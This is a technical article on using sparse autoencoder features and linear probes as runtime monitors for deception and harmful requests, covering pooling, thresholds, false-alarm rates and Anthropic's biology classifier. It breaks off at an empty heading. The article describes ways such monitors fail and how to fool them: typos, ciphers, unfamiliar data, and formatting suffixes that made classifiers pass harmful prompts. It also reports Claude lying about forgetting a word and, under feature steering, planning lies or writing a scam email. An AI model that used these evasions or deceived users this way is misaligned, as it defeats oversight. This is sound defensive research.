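# Sparse features read at each token as runtime monitors for deception, harmful intent and unsafe reasoning

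## Hidden states, sparse features and linear probes

A large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, holds a long vector of numbers for each token, or piece of text, it processes, and people cannot interpret those numbers by looking at them. Around 2023, researchers began to rewrite each vector as a short list of active features, many of which have a meaning that a person can state, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in a program, or somebody keeping a secret. If a feature for secrecy exists, software could check it while the model runs and step in when it becomes active. A detector that scores a model's internal state while the model reads a prompt or writes a response is called a runtime monitor. The question is whether a feature read at one token can show that a model is deceiving someone or pursuing a harmful aim, and show it soon enough for anyone to act.

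### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. At any one token and layer the model holds one vector, the hidden state (many papers say "activation"). Monitors usually take it from the residual stream, a view of the network that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token starts with a vector h(0) that encodes which token it is. Every component in every layer then reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After layer L the stream holds

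h(L) = h(0) + everything that the components of layers 1 to L have added

and, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out, components have no other channel for passing information between layers and positions. This makes the stream a natural place to read.

Some components, the attention heads, also read the streams of earlier tokens, but never of later ones. The hidden state at the fortieth token can therefore carry information about the first forty tokens and about what the model has computed from them up to that layer. A monitor that reads the middle layer has no access to what the upper half of the network computes afterwards.

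A language model runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one by one, and *AlignedServe* (2026), a paper on serving systems, stresses that each token depends on all the tokens before it. A monitor can therefore score the prompt before any of the response exists, then read a new hidden state with each token. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives the example of 10 milliseconds per token, or 100 tokens per second for one user. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes five seconds, and an alarm at token 50 leaves four and a half seconds, which is ample time for software to stop the answer but too little for a human reviewer to step in.

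*ForeSight* (2026) uses the hidden states after the first generated token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful, which is close to the earliest a warning could come. A monitor that runs during decoding must also add little computation. *AERIC* (2026) calls this condition "same-pass", meaning that at each step the monitor may use only quantities the model has already computed, without running the model again or repeatedly calling a second one. A judge that reads the finished text has to wait until generation ends, and *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) gives this delay as the main argument for monitoring internal activations.

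### Sparse autoencoders

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) adopts the view that a model represents a concept, such as deception, as a direction in the space of hidden states. On this view, the model fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by keeping them almost, rather than exactly, at right angles. Each number in the hidden state is then involved in many concepts. A single number therefore doesn't seem to stand for deception, and reading a concept requires recovering its direction.

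A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this. It has two equations, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give in essentially this form:

f = s(W_enc h + b_enc)

h_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

The first, the encoder, turns the hidden state h into a much longer list f of feature activations, none of them negative. The function s sets most of them to zero. The second, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation h_hat by adding up the directions of the active features (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its activation. W_enc, W_dec and the two b's come out of training on a large stock of hidden states, and nobody has to label any of them. Training minimises

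‖h − h_hat‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(f) is a sparsity penalty, a charge for using features. Without the penalty the SAE could spread every hidden state over thousands of features and explain nothing.

In a toy example, the hidden state is h = (2, 0.1, 1) and four features have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0). The encoder uses the same four directions, and the b's are zero. The dot product of each direction with h gives the raw scores 2, 0.1, 1 and −1.28. The simplest choice of s, the ReLU, zeroes only negative scores, so three features stay active. JumpReLU, the rule in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature its own threshold and zeroes any score below it. With every threshold at 0.5, only two features stay active, which gives f = (2, 0, 1, 0) and h_hat = (2, 0, 1). If feature 1 is labeled "keeping a secret" and feature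 3 is labeled "email", a monitor can report "keeping a secret" at 2 and "email" at 1 for this token.

The reconstruction omits the weak feature, which had a value of 0.1. Keeping it would have reduced the squared error by 0.01 but added one more active feature, so when the penalty is λ times the number of active features (the L0 penalty), dropping it lowers the total loss if λ exceeds 0.01. Many earlier SAEs instead penalised the sum of the activations (L1), which is easier to train on but makes the activation of every active feature too low. Lowering feature 1 from 2 to 2 − δ increases the error by δ² and reduces the penalty by λδ, so the total loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues switched to L0 to avoid this shrinkage.

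TopK, the rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), needs no penalty because it keeps the k highest scores and zeroes the rest. With k = 2, it agrees with JumpReLU on the toy case. But if the middle number of h rises from 0.1 to 0.9, JumpReLU reports three features, while TopK still drops feature 2 because two others scored higher. TopK can therefore zero a deception feature just because k other features score higher on that token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a hybrid that picks the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens during training and switches to a fixed threshold when the SAE is in use. A monitor needs that switch because otherwise its reading of one user's conversation would depend on whose text was in the same batch.

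Real dictionaries are far bigger. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, so the features missed up to 35%. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active over ten million tokens.

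### What a label is worth

Training produces feature directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. No other method is practical for millions of features, and the labels make the dictionary searchable. But each label is a guess based on a handful of selected examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call a feature description a hypothesis and rank the evidence for it. They consider the evidence weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. It is stronger if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen texts, both those that should activate it and those that should not, and strongest if the label also predicts activity correctly on near misses chosen to prove it wrong.

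Templeton and colleagues tested what one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents. It was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function, which suggested that it might be a feature for typos. But it was inactive when they put the same misspelling into an English sentence, and active when they tried division by zero and invalid inputs to functions. These results ruled out "typos" and were consistent with "errors in code", though the team suspected that many other features cover other kinds of error.

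They also measured specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. Low specificity produces false alarms. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, graded about a thousand activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations matched the labels very well and weak ones less so, though the team had picked these four features because their meaning was plain. They could not rigorously measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature becomes active when the concept is present. This is a serious gap for a monitor, because a feature with low sensitivity misses cases without anyone noticing.

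*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) scores a proposed meaning for a feature by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active examples that fit the meaning, and recall is the share of fitting examples on which the feature is active. Suppose 100 texts contain a lie, and a feature is active on 40 texts, 36 of which are among the 100. Its precision is 90%, so anyone who looks at its top examples will readily label it "lying", but its recall is only 36%, because it is inactive on 64 of the texts that contain a lie.

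Features can have low recall because an SAE may split one concept over several features, or because a specialised feature may absorb cases that belong to a broader one, leaving the broad feature at zero although its concept is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that information can be present even when its feature is inactive. They also report a comparison in which, in several settings, SAEs trained on randomised networks got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real ones. A dictionary's good average score is therefore weak evidence that any particular label is correct. Later experiments with "deception" features in a lying game showed that labels can be wrong in practice.

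### Linear probes and SAE probes

There is an older and more direct way to read a hidden state. A linear probe is a classifier for one property, trained on labelled hidden states. In the version that *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses to predict harmful responses before the first output token, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high on the harmful examples and low on the benign ones. Probes began as diagnostic tools, for finding out what information a network's layers contain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces that use to 2016 and describes how later researchers turned probes into safety monitors.

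An SAE probe is the same sort of classifier, but it takes the feature activations f as input instead of h. It needs the same labelled data, with examples that have the property and examples that lack it. These are fairly easy to get for harmful requests but hard to get for deception, because a false statement is a lie only if the model had the truth available, and the text alone may not show whether it did. The SAE itself is trained without labels. The simplest monitor, which checks whether a single feature chosen by its name is active, can also be built without labels, but measuring how often it is wrong still requires them.

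A sparse feature is in effect a linear probe with a threshold, though it wasn't trained to detect a chosen concept. Before the threshold, its score in a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary is a weighted sum of the hidden state plus a constant, which is exactly what a linear probe computes before σ. An SAE provides millions of these features, found in advance and named, but loses whatever its reconstruction leaves out. In the toy case, a linear probe could have put a large weight on the middle number of h and used the 0.1, while an SAE probe would have received a zero. Whether the gain outweighs the loss has to be tested, and Lamsiyah and colleagues insist that anyone claiming an advantage for SAE probes compare them with supervised probes on the original hidden states, given the same information.

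### Safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the interest in using features as monitors comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024. Eight months earlier, the company had extracted interpretable features from a toy model with a single layer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that it did. Templeton and colleagues found many features relevant to safety, including features for treacherous turns, biding one's time and hiding one's strength, manipulation, secrecy, scam emails, backdoors in code and making biological weapons.

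Changing these features also changed Claude's behavior. Clamping the secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation made Claude plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. Turning up the scam feature made it write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

In one case study that came close to monitoring, the team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although a model of this kind cannot forget a word that is still in its context. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that reply. When the team clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The team tested only one prompt, chosen because it reliably produces an untruth. The researchers noticed the conflict feature by looking through the active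 features, and they saw this as an advantage of the method because nobody would have thought to train a probe for inner conflict. But the feature wasn't labelled "deception", so an alarm set in advance on features with that word in the label might not have gone off.

The same study also compared features with probes for a few concepts. The team built each probe direction by subtracting the hidden states of negative examples from those of positive ones, using the same few examples it had used to find the feature. The team could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model. It limited this finding to cases with very few examples, so the finding does not cover a company with thousands of labelled conversations.

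Anthropic's announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, said that it might be possible to use these techniques to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviours such as deceiving the user. Later tests on harmful requests, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made this look less promising. The accompanying paper was more cautious, saying that the work had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. A model that has read many stories of betrayal will have features for betrayal, and the paper distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and "actually lying in the real world". The features tend to be active on abstract discussion of a concept as well as on instances of it, so a secrecy feature may be active on a spy novel. When the researchers made small talk with Claude, asking questions such as "How do you feel?", the most active features included one for artificial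 intelligence escaping human control and threatening humanity. They warned against taking this as evidence of malicious goals.

The other worry was that the dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The rarer a concept was in the training data, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require on the order of a billion live features, and their largest SAE had about 12 million. They thought that extracting all the features in all the layers with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

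## Turning feature activations into an alarm

To turn feature activations into an alarm, an engineer picks a layer, runs the SAE's encoder on every token's hidden state, selects the relevant features and combines them into one score per token. The software then pools the token scores into a score for the whole response and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software logs the conversation, escalates it to a stronger check or stops the answer. The later steps have little to do with interpretability, but they can change the error rates by tens of percentage points.

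### From hidden state to token score

Engineers usually choose the layer by trial. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. It chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, training on part of the data and scoring on the rest. Reading more layers can help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's probes on recorded jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

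Reading an extra layer adds almost no overhead to a linear probe, but an SAE monitor needs another dictionary for that layer. Encoding also takes far more computation. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries of 65,536 features on hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a full encoding takes about 268 million multiplications per token, against 4,096 for a linear probe. A monitor that reads one feature can avoid most of this computation if the feature has its own fixed threshold, because it then needs only that feature's row of the encoder. With TopK, it has to score every feature, because only the highest-scoring ones are kept.

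The next step is to select features, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes 1,000 texts that contain reasoning and 1,000 that don't, cuts each to 64 tokens and records every feature's highest activation on each text. It then ranks the features by the gap between the two group averages, measured in units of their spread. To be kept, a feature must have a large enough gap, pass a significance test and reach an AUROC of at least 0.6 on its own, which is a low bar. The paper uses the top 100 features that meet these criteria. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), which describes a detector that labels every token, also tries selecting features afresh at each token instead of using a fixed list.

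The score for token t can then take one of three forms. The simplest is the activation of one named feature:

s(t) = f_i(t)

A sparse probe adds up a few features, perhaps five or twenty, with weights learned from labelled examples:

s(t) = b + w_1 f_1(t) + … + w_k f_k(t)

The third design uses the same sum over thousands of features, or puts a small neural network in its place.

When an alarm reads one named feature, a reviewer can see at once why it went off. But the alarm misses cases, because SAEs split concepts across features. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, cites measured averages of roughly 1.5 to 3 features per concept. If a concept is split over 2.5 features, each is active on only about 40% of the samples that contain the concept, so a monitor built on one of them misses the other 60%.

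A sparse probe can recover much of this by combining a few features. Three features that cover 40%, 35% and 20% of the cases without overlap would cover 95%, and the reviewer can still see which of them was active. A classifier on thousands of features can also use those that are weak evidence on their own. But it has thousands of weights to fit, so it needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting, and the explanation for an alarm is a long list of small contributions.

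### Pooling the token scores

A response of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 scores, and the monitor needs one decision. The common rules are

mean = (s(1) + … + s(n)) / n

maximum = the highest s(t)

windowed maximum = the highest average over any w consecutive tokens

Suppose two answers are each 1,000 tokens long. The harmless one is a history essay that scores 8 on the name of a nerve agent and 0 everywhere else. The harmful one scores 6 on the 40 consecutive tokens that contain the instructions and 0 on the other 960.

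| Pooling rule | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| Windowed maximum, 16 tokens | 0.5 | 6 |

The maximum ranks the essay above the instructions, so any threshold that catches the instructions also flags the essay. A single stray token can cause this because the other 999 don't affect the maximum. The mean ranks the two correctly here, but it depends on length. If the same 40 tokens appeared in a conversation of 100,000, the conversation's mean would drop to 0.0024, below the essay's. The windowed maximum separates the instructions from the essay at either length.

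Windows delay the alarm slightly. With a threshold of 5, a maximum would trigger the alarm at the first of the 40 tokens, while the 16-token window would trigger it at the fourteenth. A harmful passage much shorter than the window could also go undetected.

Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens when they train their probe. When the probe runs they switch to an exponential moving average,

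m(t) = γ s(t) + (1 − γ) m(t − 1)

because it requires storing only one number between tokens, where a window would need the last 16 scores.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a live monitor raises an alarm at the first step where its signal crosses a fixed threshold. Whatever the signal is, this rule implicitly takes its maximum over time. The designer can still choose how much to smooth the signal before applying the threshold.

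The effect is strong in real tests. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary code. The pattern matches the toy example, although these probes read raw activations rather than sparse features and differ from one another in more than their pooling rule.

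| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Trained with learned token weights, read with a maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Learned weights inside 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training directly on long prompts also worked. A probe trained this way, with learned weights over the whole prompt, missed 1.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but its training took 22 times as much compute.

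The mean is better when the evidence is spread out. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean and two kinds of weighted average beat the maximum and the windowed maximum at recognising high-stakes conversations. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum came close on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to identify the stakes. Monitors for a single dangerous instruction and for slow manipulation over many turns should therefore probably use different rules.

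A monitor can also pool before the SAE instead of after it. Wang and colleagues point out that a feature of an ordinary SAE can be active on the word "wait" whether a model is abandoning a line of reasoning or telling someone to wait by the entrance. They trained SAEs on hidden states averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. After they removed the cue words from the text, a chunk-level SAE still detected backtracking with 66% recall, compared with less than 5% for two token-level SAEs. The order of pooling and encoding matters because the encoder sets scores below a threshold to zero. If only one token in a 32-token chunk has a score, and that score is 8, the average is 0.25, which a threshold of 0.5 sets to zero. An SAE that encodes each token separately keeps the 8. A monitor that reads whole chunks also has to wait for each chunk to fill.

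### Agreement across a segment

Smoothing reduces the effect of a stray token, but the probe remains just as sensitive to vocabulary. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that live probes still flagged harmless conversations full of biological or chemical terms, even though the training data in earlier work already included plenty of harmless technical text. They attributed this partly to the training objective, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the outcome, so they changed the objective.

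Their probe averages its scores over the last 16 tokens, as Cunningham's does. During training it then takes the eight highest windows and averages those:

z = (sum of the eight highest window scores) / 8

Training pushes z up for harmful conversations and down for harmless ones. For harmless conversations, it also penalizes variance in the window scores, with more weight on high scores, so a sharp peak raises the loss more than a gentle rise. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made the probe slightly worse. He and colleagues explain that the evidence in a harmful exchange can appear in separate places, such as a request at the start and the details much later. Eight windows worked better than four or sixteen.

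A single spike can make all eight windows "agree", because the windows advance one token at a time and the spike falls into 16 of them. The eight-window rule affects which weights the probe learns, but during generation the monitor uses a moving average instead.

Still, the gains were large on biology. He and colleagues mainly report a variant of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because a deployed monitor has to work in that range. Compared with a probe trained with Cunningham's objective, the new probe raised this score from 65.4% to 82.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 60.9% to 80.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 70.5% to 84.6% on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama, the eight-window rule accounts for 13.5 of the 16.8 points and the variance penalty for the rest. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, so most of the improvement would not have been visible from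 that metric.

The paper also reports a 35.55% gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. This gain is probably in percentage points, because the 16.80% figure reported with it is exactly the difference between the two Llama scores.

The evidence is weaker for chemistry, where the Llama score rose from 78.9% to 81.7% but the new probe's results varied by about 2.6 points between runs. The gain was about a point or less on general high-stakes conversations, and simpler pooling rules sometimes scored higher.

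The vocabulary problem also remained. He and colleagues wrote 448 innocent prompts containing alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues, translations and email rewrites. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the main tests. Most probes also flagged players asking for tips on a video game about spreading a virus. A probe does seem to respond to more than the characters in a prompt, though. When the team encoded prompts in five ciphers that Llama could not read, the new probe's AUROC was 61% to 64%. After they fine-tuned Llama to read the ciphers, it rose to between 97% and 99% without retraining the probe.

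All of these probes read raw activations, and they worked better on the outputs of attention or MLP components (the two kinds of component in each layer) than on the residual stream. In chemistry, the gap between MLP outputs and the residual stream was 7 to 12 points. SAE monitors usually read the residual stream, so they may have the same disadvantage.

### False alarms per token and per response

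A threshold that is strict for one token can be lax for a whole response. Suppose harmless tokens cross it 0.01% of the time, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm in a response of 1,000 tokens is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

To keep false alarms to 1% of such responses, the rate per token would have to be about 0.001%. Taking the maximum activation across tokens also makes recall look higher than it is per token. *Many Are My Names* calculates that a feature active on 40% of individual tokens would appear active on 64% of texts that contain two such tokens.

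Real tokens are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, and overlapping windows share most of their scores. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a typo rotated the hidden state by 43° to 56° at the misspelled token, and the effect took about ten more tokens to fall below 15% of that. False alarms therefore tend to come in runs. If every run lasts ten tokens, a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token means about 1% of harmless responses are flagged, instead of the 9.5% expected if tokens were independent. In the extreme case, where a harmless response crosses the threshold at every token or at none, only 0.01% are flagged.

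The rate per token is thus a poor guide, and it is better to count whole responses. Schirmer and colleagues define a false alarm as any alarm at any step of a safe sequence, and they set the threshold on complete sequences. With n harmless conversations for calibration, one of their two methods picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 999 harmless calibration conversations and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold may produce at most nine false alarms on those conversations. A target of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 harmless conversations, and with that minimum the threshold may produce no false alarms. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to stay within the target only on average, and only if the calibration data come from the same distribution as the traffic.

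In their tests, a single threshold was competitive with methods that model the score separately at each step, and it raised the alarm earlier. The scores came from separate verifier models, whose quality mattered a great deal. Recall was close to 100% with a verifier trained to detect harm token by token, but stayed below 80% with a general safety classifier on a different dataset.

### Rare harm and a second stage

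Even a correctly measured false-positive rate can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. Precision in this example depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, since even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would have a precision of just under 1%.

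This is the base-rate fallacy, where a detector looks good on a balanced test set but then produces mostly false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misconduct from a partial record of events, accounts for this by calculating precision as if 8% of cases were malicious. It requires at least 70% precision and 75% recall, which at that base rate means a false-positive rate of at most 2.8%. None of the models met both conditions. In the example above, harm is 800 times rarer than the 8% assumed here.

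A second check on the flagged conversations can raise the share of alarms that are true, for example by keeping 90% of the true alarms and clearing 99% of the false ones.

| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

If a human reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the alarms in the first row take about 840 hours to review and those in the second about 15. However, adding the second stage lowers overall recall from 95% to 85.5%. The second stage runs on only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be a large language model that would be too expensive to run on all of it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both combine probes that need little compute with larger models in this way.

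The 99% is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The second stage has to clear conversations that the first stage wrongly flagged, and it will clear far fewer than 99% of them if both stages respond to the same alarming words. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate language model than two language models' scores were with each other, so a probe is useful alongside a classifier that reads the text. A second classifier on the same SAE features would probably add less.

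Designers also have to decide which conversations to escalate. One option is to escalate everything above a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds, accepting the probe's classification at both extremes and sending only the scores in between to a language model. McKenzie and colleagues escalate the conversations closest to the median score. That suits their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes, but in traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the conversation with the median score is an ordinary harmless chat.

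The response to an alarm should depend on the monitor's precision. At 0.9% precision, a company can log alarms or escalate them, but stopping every flagged answer would interrupt 9,999 harmless conversations to block 95 harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues judged that neither their own probe nor the best language model they tried could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though the probe could be a good first filter. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the language model caught 55%. The probe's average AUROC on the development data was above 0.95, which again looks much better than its performance at a usable threshold.

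The threshold can be chosen by weighting each type of error by how serious it is. For the Gemini probes, Google DeepMind minimised a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, so people who work in security are wrongly flagged more often than other users.

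### Thresholds on new data

This arithmetic assumes that the error rates stay the same after deployment. Two 2026 studies tested that assumption, but for probes on raw activations rather than SAE features. An SAE computes its features from the same activations, so similar shifts in them could push a feature across its threshold, but the size of that effect is unknown.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four open models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that puts the same alarming words into safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. When tested on prompts from other sources at the default threshold (an estimated 50% probability of "unsafe"), the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of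 benign prompts that sound harmful. If such prompts made up 1% of the million conversations above, a 35% rate would mean 3,500 false alarms from these prompts alone.

Nobody had tuned that default threshold, so Tsatsos also tried one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. It caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from the other source, because those prompts got lower scores. Part of the drop may be because the probes were trained on XSTest, since probes tend to give more extreme scores to examples they were trained on.

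After a model is updated, a probe can still rank prompts well but raise more false alarms at the same threshold. When Tsatsos moved the probes, unchanged, to newer models distilled from the same base models, AUROC on the new prompts changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, but the share of benign but alarming prompts above the default threshold rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. A company that checks only AUROC after updating its model could miss this increase.

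Small changes in the text can also lower a probe's recall. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on prompts from 29 datasets to detect malicious requests to Llama-3.1-8B. It read the hidden state at the last token of the user's message. When they added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

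Three probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most half a percentage point in this case, because the errors were near the end and affected few of the tokens. With a typo in every second word, probes that pooled with learned weights or a maximum lost about 4 points, while one that averaged over all tokens lost 17. For a probe that has to read a single position, David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message and read the hidden state at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos had faded. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

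Unfamiliar data hurt the probes' performance more than typos did. When the team tested the probes on a whole dataset left out of training, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, even without typos. On the left-out datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts, the single-position probe caught only 38.9% of the malicious ones at a 1% false-positive rate, even when the team reset the threshold for each dataset. The added text raised that to 47.2%.

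## Harmful requests: Anthropic's biology classifier and Google DeepMind's jailbreak test

Harmful requests are probably the easiest target for a monitor, because the evidence is already in the prompt and labelled examples are fairly easy to get. Anthropic in 2024 and Google DeepMind in 2025 both trained classifiers on SAE features to detect such requests and compared them with linear probes on raw activations. Anthropic's SAE classifiers did slightly better than the probes in some tests. Google DeepMind's did worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts, and the team cut back its research on SAEs.

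### Anthropic's biology classifier

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. (SAEs are a type of dictionary learning.) They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

Anthropic's team used a research model with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet, and had a feature dictionary for each. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one million features. The team included extra biology text in the training data for both dictionaries so that they would represent biology more faithfully. The main classifiers were logistic regressions, which use the same formula as the linear probe described earlier, and took their input from the middle layer. The team trained them on synthetic prompts and tested them on several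 other synthetic sets and on one called "human".

The classifier needs one vector per prompt, so the team used either the features at the last token or each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The second method lets the classifier add up evidence from different tokens. Suppose a harmful prompt activates a feature for dangerous pathogens at 5 on token 12 and a feature for aerosols at 4 on token 60, and both features have a weight of 1. The prompt scores 9. A history question that only mentions the pathogen scores 5 and a question about asthma inhalers scores 4, so a threshold of 7 separates the harmful prompt from both. If the monitor scored each token first and then took the maximum, the harmful prompt and the history question would both score 5.

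Sparse features suit max pooling. A feature is zero on most tokens, so a high maximum means its concept probably came up somewhere. A raw activation value is almost never zero and is involved in many concepts, so its maximum could come from any of them. With max pooling, the features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic datasets, and without it they lost that advantage. But max pooling also helped the raw activations on these datasets, so part of the gain came from the pooling alone.

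On the "human" set, the advantage disappeared. In the small model, reading the last token worked better than max pooling, and in Sonnet the raw activations slightly beat the features. Bricken and colleagues suspected overfitting, because max pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. If the "human" set is the closest to what real users write, its results matter most for a monitor.

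The best result for features came from unfamiliar formats. The team converted one synthetic test set into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. On this set, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90, a larger gap than on the original text. In one example, when a biology student's question about recovering from pneumonia was written in text-message spelling, the raw classifier changed its classification, while the feature classifier still labelled it harmless. However, these results come from only one dataset, and the feature dictionary was trained on a mix that was 90% biology.

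The team also looked at the residual, h − h_hat, the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding it to the features closed the gap where features had done worse than raw activations. Surprisingly, a classifier that used only the residual did about as well as the others. Bricken and colleagues guessed that this was because the L1 penalty shrinks each active feature and the amount lost stays in the residual, but they did not test this.

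### An attack found by reading the features

The features were most clearly useful for exposing a flaw in the synthetic data. One feature had a large negative weight, so it lowered the harm score when active. It was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings, and most synthetic prompts with such requests happened to be harmless.

To exploit this, Bricken and colleagues wrote three suffixes in that style, one of which asked for an abstract of at most 150 words, and attached each to 300 harmful prompts from the training set. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 results as harmless. As a baseline, the team built suffixes from the raw classifier's largest weights. These suffixes were mostly thank-yous and changed few classifications.

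The raw classifier therefore had the same weakness, but no one found it by looking at that classifier's weights. A company could use features this way to check a monitor's training data before deployment, but an attacker with access to the same dictionary could use them too. When the team removed the formatting feature and retrained, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets and stayed the same on the "human" one. Several of the synthetic test sets therefore shared the flaw, and scores on them were probably too high.

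Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which are less accurate than logistic regression but easy to read. A simplified tree used just three features: dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. However, they concluded that features add a lot of complexity and that raw activations may be better where performance matters most. Anthropic's later probes against jailbreaks, described by Cunningham and colleagues, read raw activations.

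### Google DeepMind's jailbreak test

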